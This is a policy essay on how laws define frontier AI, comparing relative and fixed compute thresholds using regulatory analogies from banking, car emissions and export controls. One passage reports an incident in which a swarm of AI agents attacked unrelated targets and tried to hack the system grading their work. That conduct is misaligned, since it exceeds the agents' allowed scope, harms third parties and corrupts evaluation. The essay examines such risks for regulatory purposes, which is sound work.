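The factory in this example knows how the planner will revise the target. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) instead assumes that the planner cannot commit to a procedure in advance. In its two-period model, only the firm knows whether it is productive. If the firm produces a lot in the first period, the planner learns that it is productive and offers it less generous terms in the second, so a productive firm may imitate an unproductive one. The paper finds that the planner may have to offer better terms at the start than it otherwise would, to persuade the firm to reveal what it can do. A revision formula written into a statute is a form of commitment, so it should cause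 less concealment than an agency that decides afresh each year.

For AI, the ratchet effect is mainly a problem for conduct rules. Suppose a company invents a test that finds more dangerous abilities but costs $5 million per model. Once the company publishes the test, the test may count as part of the state of the art that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires, and the company may have to run it on every later model. The company therefore has a reason not to publish it, much as a factory owner under the BAT rules may regret inventing a cleaner process.

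Competition might weaken that reason. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which workers held back substantially without competition in the labour market, and competition nearly eliminated the effect. But a worker whose employer punishes good performance can look for another employer, while a developer can't easily choose another regulator. AI companies do compete for customers, some of whom will pay for a safer model, but that pressure works differently, and the experiments provide little evidence of how strong it is.

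Under a relative scope rule, the leading developer doesn't take on more duties by training a larger model. In the invented market with models A to G, where the threshold was a tenth of the leader's compute, G's release raised the threshold from 6 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If G's developer had used only as much compute as A, it would have had the same duties, because the threshold would have stayed at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of A's compute.

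The leader may even want the reference point as high as possible. If the company behind G also sells B, releasing G takes B out of scope. A regulator therefore has to check for inflated compute figures as well as understated ones. Comparing each model with the largest one from any other company would remove this motive, but the leader would then face a slightly different threshold from everyone else.

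Hiding the best result does less harm. If the leader conceals G, the threshold stays low and B and C remain covered. Their developers could reasonably complain, but the public would lose protection only if the law failed to cover G.

### Agreements not to advance

Companies can also hold back together. In July 2021 the European Commission decided that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had illegally limited competition over a technology that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by spraying in a urea solution, sold as AdBlue. According to DieselNet, a technical website on diesel engines, the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information, so each could be confident that the others would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission called such extra cleaning "over-fulfilment"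 in the announcement reproduced by EUbusiness.

The cartel lasted from June 2009 to October 2014. The EU fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding on car emission* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to DieselNet, this was the EU's first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets.

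The case shows that competitors can coordinate to keep a technology from improving, even for five years. The emission limits were fixed numbers, so the case is not evidence that a relative rule causes such coordination. If the limits had followed the cleanest car on the market, the companies would have had another reason to hold back.

An older American dispute comes closer to that situation. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing smog controls. California had decided in 1960 to require exhaust controls only after the state had certified at least two workable devices, so the carmakers had nothing to install as long as nobody offered any. In 1964 the state certified four devices from other manufacturers, and the carmakers soon announced that they could fit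 their own to the 1966 models. They settled the federal case later in 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, without admitting wrongdoing. No trial tested the government's evidence, but the episode suggests that a moving standard is harder to game when outsiders can advance it. In AI, universities and independent evaluators could advance safety tests in this way.

AI developers would have reason to make such an agreement under a conduct rule, since they could all avoid a costly new safeguard by not developing it. They would gain nothing under a relative scope rule, because if every developer halved its training compute, the threshold would halve too and the rule would cover the same models.

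Competition law is the main protection against such agreements, and AI companies have asked for an exemption from it so that they can discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Even if the companies are sincere, an exemption broad enough to cover proposals to slow frontier AI development might also protect an agreement to keep safety testing at its current level. Legislators who want both an exemption and a state-of-the-art duty would have to explicitly exclude that kind of agreement from the exemption.

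### Banks that shrink in December

Banking offers the closest parallel to a relative definition of frontier AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators began to list the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses.

To find these banks, regulators use about a dozen measures of activity, such as lending across borders. For each one, they divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of roughly 80 large banks. The bank's score is the weighted average of these shares in hundredths of a per cent, so a bank whose average share is 1.3 per cent scores 130, which is enough to put it on the list. Above that, the scores fall into bands 100 points wide, and moving up a band usually raises the capital requirement by half a percentage point of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

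One bank's decisions therefore change other banks' scores, as the ECB (2023) points out. Suppose a bank scores 128 and the total then falls by 3 per cent because other banks shrink. Its score rises to 132, and it joins the list even though it hasn't changed.

Most of the figures come from a single day, the last of the bank's financial year. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, studied quarterly data on 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020. The scores of the listed banks fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and some by more than 70. Without this dip, up to 13 banks would have faced tougher rules in at least one year. Three would have joined the list and ten would have moved up a band. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the dip reduced the capital these banks had to hold by more than €31 billion a year.

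Banks also shrink in December for other reasons, including taxes and contributions to deposit insurance. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tried to isolate the rule's effect by following 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks just below the edge of a band, which had the most to gain from a lower score, with the rest. The two groups behaved alike at year-end until regulators introduced the extra capital requirements in 2016. After that, the banks near an edge cut back significantly more. Naylor and colleagues conclude that the rule caused year-end cuts of about €30 trillion in the face value of derivatives. That is 3 to 5 per cent of the world total and nearly half of the December dip.

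These banks could not calculate their scores in advance because each score depended on all the other banks. Naylor and colleagues observed that banks just below a threshold seemed to leave themselves a healthy margin. An unpredictable threshold may therefore lead companies to cut back further, though one might expect it to discourage them from trying.

### Why American banks have two scores

The US Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) use the relative score to determine which banks go on the list and to set a minimum for their extra capital. Listed banks also calculate a second score, and the higher of the two requirements applies. Banks calculate most of the second score by multiplying their own dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, which the Federal Reserve worked out from world totals for 2012 and 2013.

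Banks had objected that a purely relative score would not reward them for becoming safer. If they all reduced an activity by the same percentage, nobody's score would fall. With fixed coefficients, a bank that shrinks lowers its score whatever its competitors do, and it can calculate that score as soon as it has its own figures. The Federal Reserve kept the relative score for the list partly because general economic growth affects it less and partly because other countries use it.

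The fixed score has since drifted, as the Federal Reserve had warned it might. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the fixed scores of the eight listed American banks rose by 18 per cent in total while their relative scores fell by 3 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). The agency attributes part of the rise to wider economic changes, including growth and inflation, rather than to greater risk. It proposes to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them every year in line with the American economy, which no single bank can move very far. It would also replace many year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the changes, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

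An AI law could do the same, using a relative rule to decide which developers it covers and fixed requirements for what they must do. Developers would then have no reason to hold back better safeguards, though the requirements would need regular updating.

Averaging is less useful for AI, because a model's training compute can't shrink for a few days and then recover. But if a higher threshold applies to training runs that start after 1 April, a company may delay a run planned for March. Few companies would wait much longer than that while their competitors were training.

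### Whether coverage costs enough to avoid

Banks had a lot to gain from a cheap and temporary change, whereas an AI developer that stays small to avoid regulation gives up a better product. Whether that is worth it depends on how heavy the duties are, and so far they are modest. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. The EU's duties are heavier, since developers must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

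Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $500 million, the point at which SB 53's strictest duties begin, would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on compliance. If building a weaker model would cost the company more than $10 million a year in profit, it does better to build the stronger model and comply. Leading developers are much larger and have more to lose by falling behind, so the present duties are unlikely to make any of them slow down.

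The argument is weaker for companies near the threshold. If the threshold is a tenth of the leader's compute, the developers closest to it are far behind the leader and may sell mainly on price, so they lose little by trimming a training run. The evidence on Japanese cars is therefore a better guide to their behaviour than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Changing a measurement is also easier than changing a model. If a law relies on developers' own test scores, a company that wants a low score could test less thoroughly. Kaplan has made a similar point about loss. The bank studies suggest that some companies would do this if the reward were large enough. Compute is harder to understate than test scores, and independent testers could check the scores.

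Heavier duties would also give the leading companies more reason to contest their coverage. A company that expected the limits on self-improving AI in California's SB 27 to delay its next model by six months would have a much stronger reason to do so than one that has to publish a report.

### Standards that can move down

A rule that follows the best performer normally becomes stricter or stays the same. But some AI companies have written safety policies that can become weaker, because those policies depend partly on the least careful competitor.

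The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

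The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision. If a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also dropped its promise to hold back a model unilaterally until adequate safeguards were ready.

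Both companies argue that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, a strict filter on a similar model prevents little harm and annoys legitimate users. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence. The same reasoning lay behind the American export rule that exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

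Critics reply that the company deciding whether a competitor's model is comparable has a financial interest in the answer. The claim that one more unprotected model adds little risk is also doubtful if that model has hundreds of millions of users or is easier to use than the first. Once one company has relaxed a safeguard because of a competitor, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its competitor slows this decline in safeguards but does not set a minimum level of protection.

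California's SB 53 would not necessarily prevent a company from relaxing a safeguard. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a company that relaxes a safeguard under a clause in its own framework is still following that framework.

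## Whether the definition keeps its purpose as the frontier moves

A definition of frontier AI can stop working even if no company games it. A rule's effects can change a great deal while its text stays the same, because the world around it has changed. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this policy drift in a 2004 article on American social policy. The US federal minimum wage, for example, stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years after July 2009, so inflation kept reducing its value without a vote in Congress.

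Hacker also argued that drift is often deliberate. Blocking an update to a law is much easier than repealing it, so people who dislike a law can weaken it by preventing amendments. Similarly, anyone who prefers the EU's present threshold of 10^25 FLOP only has to keep the Commission from acting. Under a relative definition, delay would not keep the threshold fixed, because it moves unless somebody stops it.

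*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses rules that use a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the lawmaker cares about. Some proxies are flawed from the start. For example, in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then used a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically in orbit.

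Other proxies work until the technology changes. In 1992 Congress added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. It expected digital tape to become the standard and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the law. After MP3 players arrived, a federal appeals court held that one of them, the Rio, was exempt because it copied music from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

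A definition of frontier AI can become outdated in three ways. Its threshold, such as 10^26 operations, may no longer separate the leading models from the rest. Training compute may stop tracking capability. Or the models nearest the frontier may no longer be the ones that legislators had reason to worry about. A relative definition, whose threshold moves with the leading models, directly addresses only the first problem.

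### Too low and too high at once

In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). "Most" may be an exaggeration, but the forecasts for the EU's identical threshold also show it covering more models over time.

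The Claude models that Kaplan wrote about in December are evidence of the opposite problem, since some of them advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that Anthropic's compute figures include reinforcement learning. California's SB 53 requires a report with each new model above 10^26 FLOP. A developer could therefore release one of the best models in the world without a report, even if an earlier, larger model had already brought the company under the law.

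Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26 FLOP. He supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods have since made training roughly three times as efficient. If so, an equally strong model would now need about 10^26 FLOP, and a law that covers only models trained with more than that might not apply to it. These are an outsider's guesses, but a threefold gain in efficiency is modest by recent standards.

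Anthropic's Sam McCandlish believes that relying on the training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone has already left the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded their work, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

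Sacks and McCandlish can both be right, because lowering the threshold brings in efficient models at the frontier but also inefficient ones far behind it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the two versions of California's SB 1047 each dealt with one side of this problem. The May 2024 text could cover strong models trained with little compute, while the $100 million cost floor in the final text would have excluded large models once computing became cheap.

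A relative threshold based on compute would mostly satisfy Sacks, since it rises with the largest training run and keeps smaller companies outside the definition. It would worsen McCandlish's problem, because each larger run by a rival would leave an efficient model further below the threshold.

### Supercomputers and the failure of a measure

American export controls on supercomputers went through the same stages over about fifteen years. The rules measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its design. Officials repeatedly raised the threshold.

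| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Licences for countries such as China, Russia and India |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The same |
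| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The civilian threshold stayed the same for almost four years after 1995, and in 1997 Congress slowed updates further by requiring 180 days' notice before some new figures took effect. By 1999 the limits applied to desktop computers, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 with tanks and joked that the government had classified it as a weapon.

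Tying the threshold to the fastest machine would have avoided some of this. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by measured speed, the top machine ran at 170 billion operations a second in November 1995 and 2.1 trillion in June 1999, about 12 times as fast. If the civilian threshold had risen in proportion, it would have been roughly 87,000 in mid-1999 instead of 12,300. By late 2001 the top machine was 42 times as fast as in 1995. Over about the same period, officials raised the civilian threshold 27-fold and the military one 95-fold, so the thresholds ended up in the range a formula would have produced, but after long delays.

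The fastest machine was a doubtful reference point, though. The leader in 1999 was a one-off computer built for American nuclear weapons research, and its speed was a poor guide to what a foreign buyer could get from an ordinary shop. In 1995 Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had proposed a different method in a study for the US government. Officials would set the threshold above the performance that buyers could easily obtain and below the performance that important military applications needed, and they would review both levels regularly. If easily obtainable performance ever exceeded what those applications needed, controls would serve little purpose. This threshold also moves with technology, but it follows what is widely available, much as the rescinded AI Diffusion rule followed the best open-weight model.

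No MTOPS threshold could have worked, because buyers learned to link many ordinary computers, each below the threshold, into a cluster that could do a supercomputer's work. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective, largely because they applied to individual machines. The Commerce Department did not replace MTOPS with a different measure until 2006.

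AI law could repeat the mistake by measuring individual models. A swarm of agents resembles a cluster, because each agent may run on a modest model while the group does something none could do alone. Caputo warned in 2025 that the EU AI Act's choice of the word "model" was becoming a problem as systems and agents became important sources of risk. He also doubted whether the phrase "cumulative compute used for its training" could cover models that gain much of their ability from reasoning while they answer a question. That reasoning uses compute after training has ended.

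Pretraining loss has a similar gap because it leaves out reinforcement learning, and companies could also distort it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. That model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z came up, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is.

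A relative definition based on any of these measures would keep producing a threshold after the measure had failed. That failure would be harder to notice than the failure of a fixed threshold, which looks out of date.

### When a better model appears

The main objection to relative definitions would remain even if capability could be measured perfectly. A model that can help someone make a virus or break into a hospital's network can still do so after a rival releases a better one. A relative definition eventually exempts the older model from the law's requirements anyway, even if legislators passed the law because of that model.

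How much this matters depends partly on how soon other people can get the same abilities without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, and its developer cannot take it back. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

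If the threshold is a tenth of the leader's compute and compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a leading model stays in scope for 17 to 20 months. At the current lags between downloadable and leading models, a model with similar hacking skills would have been available for anyone to download for at least ten months before the original left scope. A model that was never the leader leaves scope sooner after its release, but it is just as far behind the leader when it does.

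If the rule covered only models with at least half of the leader's compute, a leading model would drop out after five or six months, before an open-weight model had caught up in cybersecurity. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the fraction has to be below about 0.39 for coverage to last seven months. A drafter could use the lag to choose the fraction, but would have to check the lag regularly. It would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, and it may already be longer for some skills than for others. The gap in compute is also only a rough guide to the gap in capability.

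Supporters of a relative definition can reply that the law is mainly for risks nobody understands yet. Testing a new model, reporting incidents and giving evaluators access all help people find out what it can do. By the time a model is a year and a half old, millions of people have used it and researchers have had plenty of time to find its dangerous abilities, so another round of testing would probably reveal less. This argument is weaker if users can make an old model more dangerous by giving it new tools.

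Society can also adapt. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, companies can fix them, then use better models to look for more. A model's danger therefore depends partly on the frontier, because an attacker with last year's model may face defenders with this year's. But some adaptations take much longer than others. A software company can issue a patch in days, though a hospital may take months to install it. Protecting people from a new virus may require a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, and a better chatbot doesn't protect them until someone has developed, tested and distributed that vaccine.

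The remaining reply, which also appears in the AI Diffusion rule and the companies' safety policies, is that controlling an ability achieves little once it is widely available. This argument is weaker against requiring developers to report incidents than against restricting exports. Safeguards on a popular chatbot may also still stop people who would never download a model and remove its refusals.

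The objection is therefore most serious for duties that guard against lasting dangers such as biological weapons, and much less serious for duties that help people learn about a new model. A law whose scope depended only on distance from the frontier would treat both kinds of duty the same way. Legislators could add protections for older models, but they would have to base them on something other than the relative definition.

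### If progress stopped

If the largest training run stayed the same size for several years, the relative definition would work like a fixed threshold, and the list of covered models would keep growing as it does under one. In the invented market with models A to G, the largest run, G, used 4 × 10^27 FLOP, so with k = 0.1 the threshold would stay at 4 × 10^26 FLOP. No model would drop out of scope, and smaller developers would catch up. A company that could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP today and increased its compute fivefold a year would cross the threshold in about 15 months.

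If the frontier stopped moving, a definition tied to it would keep covering the same models. Whether that is a problem depends on why the law exists. If legislators were worried about unfamiliar abilities, they would be regulating models whose abilities had been familiar for years. But if the law was meant to prevent biological weapons, dangerous models would stay in scope, which is what critics of the relative definition want.

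The compute used in the largest training run can also stay flat while capability improves, as happened after Grok 4 became the largest known run in July 2025. A compute-based threshold then does not move, even though models on both sides of it become more capable. A legal halt could have a similar effect if it covered only some kinds of progress. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced a package on 7 December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Developers could presumably still improve their models in other ways meanwhile. Larsen and colleagues analysed a pause in which nobody trains a model with lower pretraining loss for at least a few months, and thought it would be good but less effective than some alternatives. If a relative definition measured loss, its threshold would stay fixed during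 that pause while companies kept making their models stronger with reinforcement learning.

### If one developer leapt ahead

Faster progress shortens the time a model stays in scope. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years measured as over the two years before. If a law covered every model within 10 points of the leader, that acceleration would cut the period of coverage nearly in half without any amendment. The effect of a fixed margin can therefore change over time, like that of any other fixed number in a law.

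In an extreme case, the period could shrink to zero. Suppose a developer in the invented market trains a new model, H, with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The threshold rises to 5 × 10^27, G falls below it, and the law now covers only H. G was the most advanced model in the world the day before, and is perhaps only a few months old. People would have had hardly any time to study G or adapt to it, so the best replies to the main objection would no longer apply.

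Using the second-largest model as the reference would prevent this, unless the same developer trained two such models. The threshold would be a tenth of G's compute, so H, G and A would all be covered.

A leap in capability might also come from better methods instead of a larger training run. Amodei argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could produce a far more capable model with an ordinary amount of compute. A compute-based threshold might miss that model, as it missed model F in the invented market.

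### If a law slowed the leaders

Several proposals would deliberately slow the frontier, an approach their supporters call pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes, unlike a pause, which would halt progress and restart it later. He adds that nobody has yet settled how to do this in practice.

If the leader's compute grew more slowly, models would stay in scope longer under a relative definition. At twofold growth a year instead of fivefold, a leading model would stay above a tenth of the largest run's compute for 40 months instead of 17. Evaluators would have more time, and smaller developers would find it easier to catch up.

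Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making companies use less of their computing power for research on more capable models. In their example, the share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers. If a company's total computing power grows about fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning expected for the whole industry, and its largest training run takes a constant share of the research computing, the cut would delay growth in the computing power used for that run by about ten months. Growth would then continue as fast as before unless the regulator kept tightening the limit.

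If a competitor outside the limit increased its compute fivefold a year, its compute would grow almost fourfold in those ten months. If it started with 3 per cent of the leader's compute, it would end with nearly 12 per cent and cross a threshold set at a tenth. The relative definition would work well here, because it would start to cover the company just as it became a serious rival.

California's SB 27 would put limits of this kind into law. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would cap the share of computing power they may use for recursive self-improvement, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent checks, on how they divide their computing power between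 reducing risk, research and serving customers, as Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, says it would also delay the use of new models for AI research and could lead to absolute limits on capability.

The caps could change which laboratories count as "fastest-moving", because the test is relative. If the caps work, the five capped laboratories slow down, and a sixth may then improve faster than one of them. If the state updated the list, the sixth would be capped and the laboratory it replaced could speed up again. The five places might rotate without the industry slowing down much. Keeping a laboratory on the list for a minimum period would reduce the problem, as would ranking laboratories by how capable their models are instead of how quickly they improve.

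Anthropic has adopted a relative trigger for its own conduct. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

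The length of the wait matters. Suppose a laboratory finishes a better model every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, it uses its newest model for research most of the time. With a 90-day wait, the next model is ready before the laboratory may use the previous one for research, so its research model is always at least one generation old. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might need only six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to just 84 days.

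The trigger also depends on whose frontier counts. If the frontier is the best model in the industry, a rival could remove Anthropic's wait by releasing a slightly stronger model a week earlier, even though Anthropic's new model could speed up research inside the company just as much. If the frontier is the company's own best model, every real improvement would trigger the wait, whatever competitors did. The second reading makes more sense for a rule about self-improvement, because the danger comes from what a laboratory's new model can add to its own research.

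## Fixed floors, company-based tests and other alternatives

A purely relative definition eventually stops covering a dangerous model because a rival has built a better one, and it may never cover an efficient model. Legislators and researchers have suggested at least six other ways to decide what a law covers. Each fixes some fault of the relative definition but has a drawback of its own.

### A benchmark from 2024

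The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model "in 2024". Developers would have compared the models using common tests of general ability, according to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the June version of the bill, which removed this performance criterion.

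Specifying the year fixes the standard, so a model that meets it will continue to do so however far the frontier moves. A comparison with 10^26 models in general would slowly become harder to meet, because training methods improve and 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year. (A California Senate committee's summary of an earlier version mentions no year.) The test can also cover an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss.

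The test would have been awkward to apply. The state would have had to estimate how well a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have performed in 2024, but no company released one until Grok 3 in February 2025.

The number of covered models would also have grown quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match the 2024 standard with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026. If it falls 16-fold a year, the low end of MIRI's estimate, 4 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics worried that the wording would cover smaller models that had similar general capability but did worse on any given benchmark. Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, then replaced the test with a requirement that the model's compute cost more than $100 million.

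A dated benchmark makes sense if models become dangerous at the chosen level, but less sense if the level was a guess and millions of people have since used models at that level without disaster.

### A floor joined to a relative band

A drafter can also combine a fixed floor with a relative band. Suppose the floor is 10^26 FLOP and the band covers models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, M(t). If a model has to meet only one of the conditions, the lower number decides:

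threshold with "or" = the smaller of 10^26 and 0.1 × M(t)

If it has to meet both, the higher number decides:

threshold with "and" = the larger of 10^26 and 0.1 × M(t)

In the invented market, G's 4 × 10^27 FLOP puts the edge of the band at 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The "or" rule then covers G, A and B, while the "and" rule covers only G and A. When H enters the market with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the "or" rule covers all four models and the "and" rule covers only H.

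Once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, which could happen in 2027, the lower edge of the band is above the floor. From then on, the "or" rule is equivalent to a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the "and" rule to a relative definition, so one of the two tests in the statute has no effect. Combining them is therefore more useful if the floor and the band measure different things.

A statute could cover, for example, any model within the band *or* any model that can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If G has that ability, it stays in scope after H appears. F, which is as capable as G but used much less compute, comes into scope once tests reveal the ability. If the statute instead requires both conditions, it releases G and never covers F. It also leaves out a new leading model that has not yet shown the ability, although that model may need testing most.

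SB 1047's drafters replaced its performance test with a $100 million cost condition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the performance test widened the bill because a model could meet it instead of the compute threshold, whereas the cost condition narrowed the bill because a model had to meet both it and the compute threshold. Apart from yearly inflation adjustments, only a new statute could have changed the dollar amount.

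The drawback of joining the tests with "or" is that the definition covers more models, including some that are old but dangerous and some that are new but harmless.

### Coverage until a regulator releases the model

Under another rule, a model comes into scope when it enters the relative band and stays in scope until a regulator removes it. A rival's launch then does not change G's duties.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a developer might be exempt from certain requirements if, after months of use, its model had not materially contributed to a specified kind of risk, or if people had stopped using it. The exemption could be permanent or temporary. The developer could certify the facts itself, or an outside body or the regulator could check them.

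But a clean record can be misleading. If nobody has made a weapon with G's help because its developer blocks such requests, the record is a reason to keep the block.

The regulator also needs enough staff. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were that 14 to 16 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest. An office that could review only ten a year would fall four to six reviews further behind every year. The statute would have to specify what happens when a review is late. If the model leaves scope automatically, the public bears the consequences of the delay, and if it stays in scope, the developer does.

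Under the California Legislature's June 2024 text of SB 1047, a developer could exempt a model before training it if the model would be no more capable in general than one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake, it had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

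This exemption compares a model with a harmless one instead of with the leading model, so progress at the frontier does not affect it. But an exempt model could then serve as the comparison for the next one. If each model was slightly more capable than its developer had measured, a series of exemptions could end with a dangerous model being exempt.

### A list of familiar models

The threshold of 10^26 operations began partly as a rough test of novelty. The most capable models in 2024 had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so nobody would have had experience with a model above 10^26. *Legal Considerations* describes a more direct test, based on the Toxic Substances Control Act. Under this American law, the EPA keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the country. Any chemical not on the list counts as new, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence.

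An AI law could cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand and stop covering each one once they do. This would serve one purpose of frontier regulation, finding out what new models can do, better than ranking models against each other. If a newer model came out a month after one of these, the law would still cover the earlier model, because nobody would have had time to study it.

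However, deciding what counts as new is harder for AI models than for chemicals. A chemist can check whether a compound is already on the list, but separate training runs produce different models, so on a literal reading every model would be new. Regulators would need either a proxy, such as a large increase in compute, or a procedure for deciding which differences in ability matter.

Familiar models can also be dangerous. Regulators might already know that a model can help design a virus, and a pure novelty test would exempt the model because that danger is understood. The law would need separate rules for known dangers. *Legal Considerations* counts this separation as an advantage, because regulators can measure and reduce well-understood risks more precisely.

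### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead of particular models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems.

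They argue, in part, that training compute has become a poor guide and is hard to define. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators also have to decide whether training compute includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, or used in a run that failed and had to restart. If states decide differently, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not another.

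They also point to dangers that do not come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Rules for the company can deal with all of these. Such rules also avoid the need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or sells.

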